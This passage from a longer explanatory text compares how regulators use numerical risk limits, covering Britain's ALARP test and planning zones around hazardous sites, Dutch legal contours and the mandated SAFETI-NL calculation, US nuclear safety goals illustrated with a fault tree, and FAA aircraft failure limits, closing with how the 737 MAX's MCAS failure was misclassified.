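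Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner could reject a precaution only if there was a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Unlike in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a precaution may be compulsory even if the sacrifice is greater than the benefit.

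*Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in the trade magazine SHP, points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim and predates the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. HSE applies the *Edwards* test to the general duties in that Act, but acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance on what ALARP means.

To compare costs with lives, HSE needs a monetary value for preventing a death. In 2001 it used about £1 million, and twice that for deaths from cancer. The figure is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay £10 to reduce their risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay £1 million to prevent one expected death.

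Suppose a chemical site has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 people. That is half the frequency HSE regards as intolerable. A new shut-off system would reduce the chance to one in 100,000 a year for the next 30 years. Over that period it would prevent an average of 0.135 deaths, a benefit of about £135,000 before discounting.

If the system costs £200,000, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but under ALARP the operator would probably have to install it, because the cost is only about one and a half times the benefit. If the system costs £20 million, about 150 times the benefit, the operator could very likely refuse. Many real decisions fall somewhere between. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* offers "no simple formula", though it allows the disproportion to be greater when the initial risk is larger. An operator cannot argue that it is short of money,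 because HSE excludes ability to pay from the comparison.

Most decisions don't need a calculation like this. HSE first expects operators to follow recognized good practice, such as the precautions in its approved codes, whatever the estimated risk. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the machine must have one even if someone uses it for only a few minutes. Staff therefore know what to do, and an inspector can see whether they have done it.

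When a new technology has no established good practice, operators have to follow whatever existing practice is relevant and work out from first principles whether they should do more. If the likelihood of an accident is very uncertain, HSE assumes that the accident will happen and concentrates on its consequences.

HSE also believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences would be too extreme, "however small the likelihood". A regulator that uses numbers can therefore still prohibit things. HSE's examples of outright bans apply to particular substances and activities. In 1967, for instance, Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen whose vapour was very hard to control. An employer can obey that ban by not having the chemical, just as it can obey a ban on bribes by not paying them.

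### Three zones on a map

HSE also advises local planning authorities on what developers may safely build near hazardous sites, to limit the number of people an accident could harm. Such advice began in 1972, and the system grew after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough in 1974. HSE assumes that the operator has already taken every reasonably practicable precaution, so it advises on the risk that remains.

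HSE draws three zones around a site, based on the yearly chance that a typical resident of a house there would receive a "dangerous dose" or worse. That chance is at least 10 in a million in the inner zone, between 1 and 10 in a million in the middle zone, and between 0.3 and 1 in a million in the outer zone. A dangerous dose would cause severe distress to everyone exposed; many would need medical attention, some would need hospital treatment, and about 1% would die.

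These limits are much stricter than the tolerability limit of one in 10,000, or 100 in a million, for a member of the public. HSE's reason is that refusing permission for new houses costs relatively little, while making an existing estate or chemical works safer can be very expensive.

The limits also apply to a different harm. HSE was careless about this in 2001, describing the planning criteria as chances of a dangerous dose in one paragraph and as chances of death in the next. The difference is large, because a dose at the threshold would kill only about one person in 100.

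HSE bases the contours on the largest quantity of hazardous material the site has consent to hold. An operator that keeps its tanks half empty does not get a smaller zone, because it could fill them at any time.

HSE then gives each proposed development a sensitivity level based on how many people would be there, how vulnerable they would be and how easily someone could organize them in an emergency. The sensitivity level and the zone determine HSE's advice.

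| Level | Examples | Inner zone | Middle zone | Outer zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Small workplaces, one or two homes | Do not advise against | Do not advise against | Do not advise against |
| 2 | 3 to 30 homes at low density | Advise against | Do not advise against | Do not advise against |
| 3 | Most schools, more than 30 homes | Advise against | Advise against | Do not advise against |
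| 4 | Large hospitals, outdoor events for over 1,000 people | Advise against | Advise against | Advise against |

Specialists have to model tanks, leaks and weather to draw the contours. A planning officer needs only the map and the details of the application, which she can enter in HSE's online tool. Officers in different towns should get the same answer for the same case.

### A school in the middle zone

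Suppose a council wants to build a primary school on a 1.2-hectare site in the middle zone. Schools are normally at Level 3, so HSE would advise against it. A school on a site larger than 1.4 hectares would be at Level 4, and HSE would advise against that too. In the outer zone, HSE would advise against only the larger school.

The council wouldn't change HSE's advice by calling the school temporary, because HSE makes no allowance for time limits, or by pointing out that there are already houses closer to the plant. But if less than 10% of the school's site were in the middle zone and the rest in the outer zone, HSE would treat the whole school as in the outer zone. It would do the same if only the car park and landscaping were in the middle zone.

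HSE treats an extension to an existing school, such as another classroom, as one level less sensitive than the school itself if it adds no more than 10% to the number of people there. In the middle zone, this changes the advice for extending a Level 3 school to "do not advise against". The advice for a Level 4 school stays the same, because HSE also advises against Level 3 developments in that zone.

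This is reasonable for one classroom, but eight successive extensions of 10% would more than double the school's size. The online tool doesn't account for past development, so HSE relies on planning authorities to notice when a place is growing step by step.

In the middle zone, a typical house resident's yearly chance of a dangerous dose is between one in a million and one in 100,000. A pupil's chance at a school there would probably be lower, because pupils spend most of the year elsewhere. HSE would advise against the school mainly because young children are vulnerable and hard to evacuate, and one accident could hurt many of them. The sensitivity levels therefore add societal risk to a system whose contours measure only individual risk.

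The method deals less well with several hazards at once. If a development is near more than one hazardous site, HSE uses the strictest zone that applies and does not add up the risks. Suppose 20 proposed homes would face a yearly risk of four in a million from each of three plants. The combined risk would be about 12 in a million, enough for the inner zone, but HSE would place the homes in the middle zone and would not advise against them.

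### What changed after Buncefield

In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, and the vapour exploded. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, partly because it happened early on a Sunday morning. It was far more powerful than engineers had expected from petrol vapour in the open.

Afterwards HSE reviewed the consultation distances around all large petrol storage sites. Planning authorities must ask its advice on developments within these distances. HSE also added a "Development Proximity Zone", which extends 150 metres from the walls built around the tanks to contain spills. Planning authorities must refer developments in this zone to HSE instead of using the online tool.

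HSE still uses contours of 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million. Buncefield showed that experts had underestimated what an accident could do, and stricter values would not have fixed that. HSE calculates its contours from a representative set of foreseeable accidents. If the analysts leave out a serious one, the contours will be in the wrong place, just as Westpac's count of late reports was wrong because it left out millions that nobody had noticed. A zone of 150 metres doesn't depend on an estimate of probability, although someone still has to judge whether 150 metres is enough.

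### Who can enforce what

The tolerability figures have no legal force of their own, unlike the risk limit in Dutch law. HSE calls them "merely guidelines". An operator commits an offence under the 1974 Act by failing to protect people so far as is reasonably practicable, not simply by exceeding one in 10,000. The courts decide whether an operator has done enough.

Under the same Act, an HSE inspector who believes that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice without waiting for a trial. The notice orders the operator to stop the activity until the danger has been dealt with, and ignoring it is a crime. The inspector does not have to show that the risk exceeds any particular probability.

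In planning, HSE can only advise. A planning authority must consult HSE and consider its advice, but may still approve a school that HSE advises against, for instance because the town has no other suitable land. It must tell HSE before doing so. In England and Wales, HSE can then ask the Secretary of State to take over the decision, but it very rarely does. A court ruled in 1999 that authorities should give "great weight" to the technical advice of bodies such as HSE, and an external review in 2000 found that planning appeals largely upheld HSE's policies.

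So the planning matrix gives a clear answer that nobody has to follow, and the binding duty to reduce risk contains no number. A legal limit can contain a number when inspectors can measure the quantity it controls. Under the rules HSE described in 2001, for example, some dangerous substances had a maximum exposure limit in workplace air. Employers could not exceed it, and they also had to reduce exposure as far below it as was reasonably practicable. Inspectors can check such a limit by testing the air, but they have no instrument that measures the yearly probability of an explosion.

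Regulators can sometimes convert a probability into a quantity that is easier to assess. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as "no danger" when it decides whether to release land from a nuclear licence. It equates that risk with a radiation dose of about 10 microsieverts, which gives the site's owner a target.

### Does a limit become a licence?

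One objection to publishing a limit is that operators will treat it as permission to pollute, or to endanger people, up to that level. If the regulator tolerates a risk of one in 10,000, an operator whose neighbours face one in 50,000 has little reason to spend more on safety and may let its standards slip. Banks face the same temptation with their red levels.

ALARP is meant to prevent this. The operator at one in 50,000 must still adopt every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE expects operators to reduce most risks until they are broadly acceptable or near the bottom of the tolerable range. Even below one in a million, the operator must take any further precaution that is reasonably practicable.

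Risks in most British industries were well below the limits when HSE published them. In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death was about one in 21,000 for construction workers and one in 15,000 for those in mining and quarrying. HSE wrote that the limits "rarely bite". But this is weak evidence that ALARP works, because HSE had based the workers' limit on the most dangerous jobs, so most workers would have been below it anyway. A small group within an industry, such as roofers, can also face much more danger than the industry's average shows.

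The ALARP duty also has a stopping point. HSE allows a company that has exceeded good practice to return to it, and allows older plants to remain below modern standards when an upgrade would be grossly disproportionate. A company that has reached the recognized standard may therefore feel entitled to stop there, which is the same concern as in the objection to a number. This is less worrying if HSE and industry raise the standard as engineers learn more.

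Some companies may treat the published figures as targets anyway. HSE wrote its 2001 document to explain its own decisions, but many companies told HSE they wanted to copy the approach. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes the document as widely used in industry. A company that designs a plant to meet one in 10,000 and then stops has misread the law. If someone is killed, the company will have to show that no further precaution was reasonably practicable, and being within HSE's limit does not prove that.

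## The Netherlands: a risk number written into law

HSE's tolerability figures are guidelines, but the Netherlands has written a risk limit into law. Dutch authorities must not allow homes, schools or hospitals where the yearly risk of death from a hazardous site exceeds one in a million. This limit is 100 times stricter than HSE's for a member of the public. Authorities can enforce it mainly because the state also prescribes how to calculate the risk.

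### A fireworks depot in Roombeek

On 13 May 2000 a fireworks depot exploded in the Dutch city of Enschede, killing 23 people. The depot stood in Roombeek, a district near the centre with about 2,500 residents. According to the French Sustainable Development Ministry's *Explosion of a fireworks warehouse* (2009), the site dated from 1976, when there was less housing nearby. The company's early permit covered 18,450 kg of fireworks, according to Wiers (2016) in *Enschede 13 May 2000*. By the time of the disaster its permit covered 158,500 kg, and the company was due to move out in 2002.

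The danger had grown because there were more explosives and more people lived nearby. One official can approve a larger explosives store and another can approve new houses without either deciding that the two should be close together. A limit on the risk at each house restricts both decisions.

The Dutch already had such a number. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) lists the Dutch criteria of the time as one in a million a year for new installations and one in 100,000 a year for existing ones. After Enschede, the government made the stricter figure law in a 2004 decree on external safety, meaning the safety of people outside a hazardous site.

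The limit applies to an imaginary person who stands unprotected outdoors at one spot all year. It counts only deaths within 24 hours of an accident. Because the risk is calculated for a location, a family that is out all day gets the same protection as one that never leaves home.

The Environment and Planning Act replaced the old system in January 2024 but kept this limit. The infrastructure ministry restated in a draft regulation, *Regeling tot wijziging van de Omgevingsregeling* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2024), that no vulnerable or very vulnerable buildings may stand inside the one-in-a-million contour, the line on a map that joins points with that risk. Hospitals, nursing homes and primary schools count as very vulnerable. Housing counts as vulnerable unless it is scattered, according to a notice in the municipal gazette, the Gemeenteblad (2026). For less vulnerable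 buildings, one in a million is a standard value and not a strict limit, so an isolated farmhouse has weaker protection than a street of houses.

### The frequency-fatality curve

The Dutch judged a site's societal risk using a frequency-fatality curve, a graph showing how often accidents that kill at least N people are expected at the site, for each value of N.

Suppose a site could have two kinds of accident. Each year, there is a one in a million chance of a leak that would kill 20 people and a one in 10 million chance of a burst tank that would kill 200. The yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least 20 people is the sum of the two, or 1.1 in a million. Only the burst tank would kill at least 200, so the frequency of accidents that deadly is one in 10 million.

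The Dutch guide value for an accident that kills N or more people is a yearly frequency of 10^-3 divided by N squared.

| Deaths (at least) | Guide value per year | Frequency multiplied by deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

At 20 deaths the guide value is 2.5 in a million, and the site in the example is within it. At 200 deaths the guide value is 0.025 in a million, and the site's risk is four times as high.

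Because the formula divides by N squared, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times rarer. If it divided by N, the accident would have to be only ten times rarer, and the last column would stay the same. Lauridsen and colleagues explain the squaring as a way to express the public's aversion to accidents with many casualties. The formula gives one accident that kills 100 people the same weight as 100 accidents that kill ten people each, although the smaller accidents would kill 1,000 in total.

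This can favour the site with more expected deaths. A plant with a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing ten people just meets the guide value. A plant with a one-in-5-million yearly chance of killing 100 exceeds it, even though its expected number of deaths is a fifth as large. Losing 100 people at once may do further harm, for instance by overwhelming hospitals or destroying a neighbourhood, but that doesn't explain why the formula should square the number of deaths rather than use some other power. The formula also has no upper limit on the number of deaths, so in principle someone could extend it to the death of everyone alive.

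The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009) found that European practice had converged on a limit on societal risk that falls as steeply as the Dutch curve.

The Dutch formula gives one in 2.5 million a year for 50 deaths, which is 500 times stricter than HSE's figure for a major industrial site. Authorities had to compare a site's curve with the Dutch figure and justify their decision, but they could approve a project that exceeded it.

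The law stopped prescribing the curve in 2024. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*, by the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, reports that an evaluation had found the concepts and the graph poorly suited to how administrators and citizens see risk. "Attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic clouds have replaced the curve. They show where an accident could still endanger people indoors. For instance, NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020) explains that the fire area ends where heat radiation from a burning pool or jet drops to 10 kilowatts per square metre.

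An attention area shows what an accident could do but not how likely one is, and the authority decides what precautions to require there. The authority must still consider the yearly chance that an accident kills ten or more people. Some authorities want to keep using the old guide value for that chance. The province of South Holland, for example, has written it into its own policy rules, according to its *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels*.

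### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Dutch consultants once used various programs to calculate the contour, and a 2001 comparison found that their results differed significantly. A European project called ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001, showed how large such differences could be. Seven teams from companies, research institutes, a university and a regulator analysed the same ammonia store. They had the same documents and could visit the site and question its staff. The organizers invented a nearby population denser than the real one to make differences clearer.

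Lauridsen and colleagues compared the results but could use the contours from only five of the seven teams, because one team had not calculated probabilities and another's contours were not comparable. The five teams put the average radius of the one-in-a-million contour at 820, 925, 1,150, 1,325 and 1,676 metres. Homes built 1,000 metres away would have been outside the contour by two teams' estimates and inside it by the other three.

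The teams disagreed much more about particular accidents. They estimated how often the arm that unloads ammonia trucks would break or come loose, and the highest estimate was 14,000 times the lowest, even after the organizers told them all to assume ten deliveries a year. The team with the highest figure had included faulty connections and trucks that moved by accident, and had to guess how often these happened because it had no data. It may have been too pessimistic, but it had also thought of more ways for the arm to fail.

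For a burst tank on a ship, the teams' estimates of the distance at which the gas could still kill about 1% of people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Their estimates of how much of the ammonia would evaporate when it hit the water ranged from 8% to 60%.

The spread in societal risk estimates made the Dutch guide value just as hard to apply. At a frequency of one in 100,000 a year, the teams' estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000, compared with a guide value of ten. All the teams that calculated societal risk found that the store, with its invented neighbours, exceeded the guide value. The teams also largely agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely. Their methods were therefore much more reliable for ranking dangers than for determining whether a particular house was inside a contour.

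CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes an earlier exercise of this kind on a similar ammonia installation. One participant planned to analyse the installation twice with the program SAFETI, first quickly with the default settings and then in detail. SAFETI later became the basis of the Dutch system.

### One program for every site

In 2006 the Dutch government chose SAFETI-NL, a restricted version of that program, as the only one for these calculations, and in 2008 it wrote the choice into law. Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues (2013) describe how the method works in *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method*. Although they work at RIVM, the public health and environment institute that manages the method, they are frank about its weaknesses.

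A manual lists which accidents to include and how often to assume each one happens. For a storage tank, it lists three: the tank releases everything at once, empties within ten minutes, or leaks through a 10-millimetre hole. The program works out how likely each release is to kill someone at each point around the site. It multiplies that probability by the frequency of the release, adds up the results and draws the contour. For simpler sites, such as small warehouses, the rules replace the calculation with a table of fixed distances.

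Suppose a company has three pressure vessels, and the manual gives each a one-in-2-million chance of bursting in a year. If a burst would kill someone at the nearest house 60% of the time, and there are no other hazards, the risk at the house is 0.9 in a million. A fourth vessel would raise it to 1.2 in a million. The authority would have to refuse the permit unless the company reduced the risk, for instance by putting the vessels farther from the house.

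If the law did not prescribe a method, the company could hire a consultant who thought its vessels burst half as often, and the neighbours could hire one who thought they burst more often. Under the prescribed method, neither opinion counts. The neighbours can still argue that the permit leaves out a vessel or gets a distance wrong, and a court can check that without choosing between experts. *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning* (Van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, 2013) says that the legislature chose a single program for legal certainty.

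Once the state has fixed the failure frequencies, a company can change mostly physical things, such as the number, size, pressure and location of its tanks. So although the limit is written as a probability, in practice it works much like an operating limit. Inspectors receive the input files with each report and can run the calculation themselves. They have found that the data in the files and the report sometimes differ, often because of copying errors.

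The result still depends on who runs the program. By 2010 about 190 organizations had a licence, which required only one employee to take a four-day course. Consultants and companies produced only about 250 analyses a year. Uijt de Haag and colleagues found that the quality of the analyses varied widely. In response, the authorities moved approval of the analyses to a few expert groups.

A change in the program can also change which buildings are legal. The ministry's 2024 draft provided for a new version from January 2025. Consultants compared the old and new contours at 59 companies, including 40 chosen because the changes might affect them. The area inside the contour grew at 19 companies, and one vulnerable building ended up inside. In such a case, even if nothing at the plant has changed, the company must reduce the risk at its source or, as a last resort, the municipality must change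 its plan for the building. The ministry judged the consequences acceptable and exempted applications already under way.

### What the steam vessels left behind

Van Xanten and colleagues, writing for the Hazardous Substances Council, tested the prescribed method on filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). The safety distance there depends on one kind of accident, in which a tanker bursts while unloading and its contents vaporise and explode. At a typical station whose tankers had no heat-resistant covering, the contour was 50 metres from the filling point. If the explosion were only 50% more likely, the contour would be at 100 metres, and if it were ten times more likely, at 190 metres.

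The risk may fall only slightly over a long stretch of ground, so a small error in frequency can move the contour a long way. Van Xanten and colleagues therefore call the method's robustness "artificially high". Consultants all get 50 metres because they have to use the same frequency.

That frequency is poorly supported. Van Xanten and colleagues traced it to three studies from 1969 to 1975 that dealt mainly with steam vessels. A Dutch study published in 1982 then cut the failure rate at least tenfold without a thorough argument. For fixed tanks, HSE assumes that this kind of explosion is 40 to 140 times more likely than the Dutch method does. If HSE is right, and this accident accounts for all the risk at the contour, someone who lives there faces a yearly risk of 40 to 140 in a million rather than one in a million. The home would still count as just safe enough under the law, although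 the upper figure would exceed even HSE's limit for the public.

Some errors make the Dutch contours too large rather than too small. Van Xanten and colleagues also compared formulas for how deadly the heat from a fireball is. The Dutch formula predicted that more than half the people within 200 metres would die, whereas HSE's formula gave a distance of 130 metres and another gave 70. Some of the errors may cancel out by chance.

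The manual has also kept at least one assumption that was apparently known to be physically wrong. It makes the chance that escaping gas ignites immediately depend on the amount released, but the cause of the accident matters too. A fire that bursts a tank, for example, will always ignite the gas. The manual's stated reason is to stay as close as possible to earlier analyses. This is understandable when a correction could put existing homes inside a contour, and the law has to change each time the software does. But it means that the consequences of admitting an error can keep the error in place.

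The method also gives companies little credit for preventing accidents. A careful operator and a careless one with the same tanks get the same contour, because the manual fixes the failure frequencies and assumes standard precautions are in place. A company can ask to use a different model, but it has to prove that the model is better and make it available to everyone else. Uijt de Haag and colleagues counted only two such requests in five years.

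Van Xanten and colleagues wanted planners to rely less on whether a result falls just above or below the limit. They suggested showing the probability and the consequences of serious accidents separately, along with the uncertainty in the estimates. This would help planners understand the danger better, but a company that was denied a permit could again ask a court to prefer its own expert's estimate.

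## Nuclear reactors and airliners: numbers joined to design rules

The Dutch wrote a risk number into law and then had to prescribe how everyone calculates it. American nuclear and aviation regulators also set numbers for the risk of catastrophe, but they use them mainly to set requirements for equipment, repairs and inspections, and inspectors enforce those requirements.

### From a neighbour's risk to the reactor core

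In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals stated in words. People near a nuclear plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other ways to generate electricity.

The Commission added two numerical objectives to show whether plants meet the goals. For the average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes. Many in the industry had argued for 1%.

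The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, puts these objectives at 1 in 2 million per year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 per year for cancer. These figures imply that an American's yearly risk of death is about 1 in 2,000 from accidents and 1 in 500 from cancer.

The risk to people living near a reactor depends on the wind, the evacuation and other things the designer doesn't control, so the NRC also uses two limits on the plant itself. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

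The Commission included the core damage figure in a trial policy in 1983, left it out in 1986 and brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". In 1997, staff proposed the figure for large early releases, which they estimated from existing risk studies would keep a plant within the objective for prompt deaths. This holds if such a release would give the average person within a mile at most a 1 in 20 chance of dying, because a twentieth of 1 in 100,000 is 1 in 2 million.

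An earlier attempt to limit releases had failed. In 1986 the Commission suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define the term, so nobody could say which accidents the limit covered. Staff tried for years to write a definition and eventually found that, at that frequency, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. In 1993 the Commission let them stop.

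The goals also leave out damage to land. The 2011 Fukushima accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, but nobody died of acute radiation sickness, so it would barely count against the objective for prompt deaths. NRC staff had pointed out this gap in 1997, citing Chernobyl. After Fukushima, the Commission decided to update its cost-benefit guidance, but it has not changed the policy statement since 1986.

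### A fault tree for a power cut

To compare a plant with these limits, engineers use fault trees to work back from core damage to the component failures that could cause it.

Suppose a reactor's core will be damaged if the plant loses its outside power supply and both emergency diesel generators fail. The figures here are invented.

1. Each generator fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 2,500, a probability of 0.0004.
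2. A shared cause, such as a flood or contaminated fuel, disables both generators one time in 1,000. Either route is enough to leave the plant without power, so the engineer adds them: 0.0004 + 0.001 = 0.0014.
3. The plant loses outside power once in 20 years on average, a frequency of 0.05 a year. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.0014 gives 0.00007 a year, or about 1 in 14,000.

The plant is within the limit of 1 in 10,000, but this one accident uses up 70% of it. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported a general principle that no single issue should account for more than about 10% of any objective, so the designer would still need to reduce the risk from this accident.

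The tree also shows which changes would help. Adding a third generator in the same building would improve the figure only to about 1 in 20,000, because the flood would disable that one too. Separating the two existing generators, so that no single flood or fuel delivery could disable both, would improve it to 1 in 50,000. An engineer who had forgotten the shared cause would have calculated 1 in 50,000 for the original design and seen no reason to separate them.

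### What the inspector checks

The NRC enforces the binding requirements in laws, regulations, orders and each plant's licence, not the limit of 1 in 10,000. The licence includes operating rules called technical specifications. A typical specification allows a plant to run with one emergency generator out of service for 72 hours. If staff have not repaired it by then, they must shut down the reactor. An inspector can use the maintenance log to check whether they complied.

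A fault tree can help the regulator choose the 72-hour limit. While one of the two generators is under repair, the plant depends on the other, which fails to start one time in 50. With the figures above, core damage is about 15 times more likely during the repair. A three-day repair adds about 8 in a million to the plant's chance of core damage that year, and a 14-day repair adds about 38 in a million. The regulator can compare those additions with the yearly limit of 100 in a million, while the operators only have to track how long the repair takes.

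In 1990 the Commission declined to make the numbers binding because the results of risk studies were still so uncertain that numerical objectives "should not be used as licensing standards or requirements". The plants whose studies it had reviewed did better than the health objectives, so it was not simply protecting plants that would have failed. The advisory committee had listed the studies' limitations in 1987: the data vary and may not apply to the plant in question, engineers do not fully understand what happens in a severe accident, and every analysis leaves something out. The commissioners also agreed that good operation is vital to safety, but they could not quantify it as they had the other objectives.

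The committee recommended that staff use the goals to judge the regulations rather than particular plants. If plants that follow the rules still pose more risk, as a group, than the goals allow, the rules are too weak. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, single out American nuclear regulation for this reason. Companies in most industries that use such limits compare their estimated risk with the limit before making a decision, whereas American nuclear regulators use the limit to work out what safety measures to require.

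The numbers still affect individual plants. If an operator wants to change its licence and its plant is above either limit, the NRC expects the change not to increase the risk. The core damage figure also helps staff decide whether they can order existing plants to add equipment beyond what adequate protection requires. Staff must show that the order would make the plant substantially safer and that the benefit justifies the cost. This demands less of operators than Britain's ALARP duty does. In a later policy paper, NRC staff wrote that the safety goal policy "was not a regulation" but had influenced the guidelines for these decisions.

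### Predictions and meltdowns

The first full American study of reactor risk, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. American power reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years in total, and one large commercial plant has had a severe core damage accident, Three Mile Island in 1979.

At the predicted rate, the chance of at least one such accident in 5,000 reactor-years is about 22%, so one accident doesn't prove that the study was wrong. It is weak evidence about the true rate, because one accident in 5,000 reactor-years is statistically compatible with a rate anywhere between about 1 in 900 and 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year. The NRC's limit is well within that range.

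The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Severe accidents have destroyed five reactor cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one core per 4,000 reactor-years, more than twice the NRC's limit. But the NRC never regulated Chernobyl or Fukushima, and a single tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns. Counting accidents rather than reactors gives one per 6,700 reactor-years or so.

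Because little can be learned from the total record, critics have looked at the parts. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American campaign group, wrote that a backup system for shutting down General Electric reactors had proved much less reliable in practice than risk studies had estimated. It also compared two plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which have the same owner and the same Westinghouse design. Watts Bar's calculated accident risk was originally about 13 times Sequoyah's, but after some recalculation it was only twice as high. The comparison doesn't show which figure was right, but a regulator that had shut plants because of the first calculation would have had to justify that decision after the second.

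### One in a billion

Airliners fly far more hours than reactors run, so aviation engineers could start from an accident record. When they set the limit for catastrophic failures, airliners were having a serious accident about once in a million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these. The engineers therefore decided that a new design should allow at most one systems accident in 10 million hours.

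The engineers then divided this allowance among the systems. As the International Federation of Airworthiness explains, they assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Each condition therefore gets a hundredth of the allowance, or one per billion flight-hours.

The figure of 100 such conditions is a convenient assumption. An aircraft with 1,000 of them, each exactly at its limit, would have a systems accident once in a million hours, which was the old accident rate from all causes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, warns that its numbers are not goals for the accident rate. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the values date from the Concorde programme, and the agency has kept them because safety in service has been acceptable.

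The limit depends on how bad the failure would be.

| Class of failure | Effect | Most it may happen, per flight-hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

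The FAA treats these as orders of magnitude. A manufacturer that calculates three catastrophic failures in a billion hours may still pass.

In words, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the life of all aircraft of that type. A fleet of 2,000 aircraft that each fly 50,000 hours accumulates 100 million hours. Over those hours, a failure at the limit has about a 10% chance of happening at least once. If all 100 failure conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have ten such accidents on average.

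### The ban on single failures

The FAA requires manufacturers to meet a design rule as well as the number. They must assume that any single part may fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and the result must not be catastrophic. If the failure of one valve could bring down the aircraft, the manufacturer has to change the design, even if it can show that the valve fails only once in 100 billion hours.

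Engineers can follow this absolute rule about a catastrophe because they can take each component in turn, suppose that it has failed and work out what would happen. Ziosi and colleagues give a similar rule, "no single failure shall cause loss of life", as an example of a safety goal that an organization would set alongside its risk criteria.

The rule also protects against mistakes in the calculation. An aircraft with a second valve will survive the failure of the first, even if an engineer underestimated how often the valve fails by a factor of 1,000. The FAA counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Two hydraulic lines would therefore break the rule if they ran side by side and one bursting tyre could cut both.

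The ban has exceptions. The FAA may accept a single failure if the physics makes it so implausible that nobody expects it ever to happen, or if it would be catastrophic only in extremely rare conditions. Other regulations cover some dangers, such as a disintegrating engine rotor.

For decades, the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures was in its guidance, including *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), but not in the regulation itself. The regulation required catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", as the older text reproduced by CustomsMobile shows. The FAA added the ban to the regulation in August 2024.

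It also added limits for pairs of failures when one of them can stay hidden. For example, a backup pump may have been broken for weeks before anyone needs it. The FAA's guidance includes a fault tree with seven combinations of failures that would each be catastrophic. Their combined probability is about 0.9 in a billion per flight-hour, which is within the overall limit, but the design still fails because it doesn't meet the added limits.

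If a hidden fault occurs four times in a million hours and nobody would find it for up to 1,000 hours, the chance that it is present on a given flight can reach 4 in 1,000. The FAA allows 1 in 1,000, which the part would just meet if mechanics checked it every 250 hours. The FAA would rather have the aircraft detect the fault itself, but where that is impractical it can require the check in the maintenance schedule. The one-in-a-billion limit then leads to a check every 250 hours, and an inspector can see whether the airline has done it.

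### How the 737 MAX passed

Both rules depend on someone first deciding that a failure would be catastrophic. Boeing got that decision wrong on the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both accidents, the sensor MCAS was using gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

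Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. It reasoned that the pilots would recognize the problem within seconds and correct it, as they would with other faults that move the same part of the tail. A major failure is allowed to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and the ban on single failures doesn't apply to it. Both rules therefore allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor.

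If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the design would have been illegal whatever the sensor's failure rate. Boeing would have had to make MCAS compare the two sensors, which it did after the crashes.

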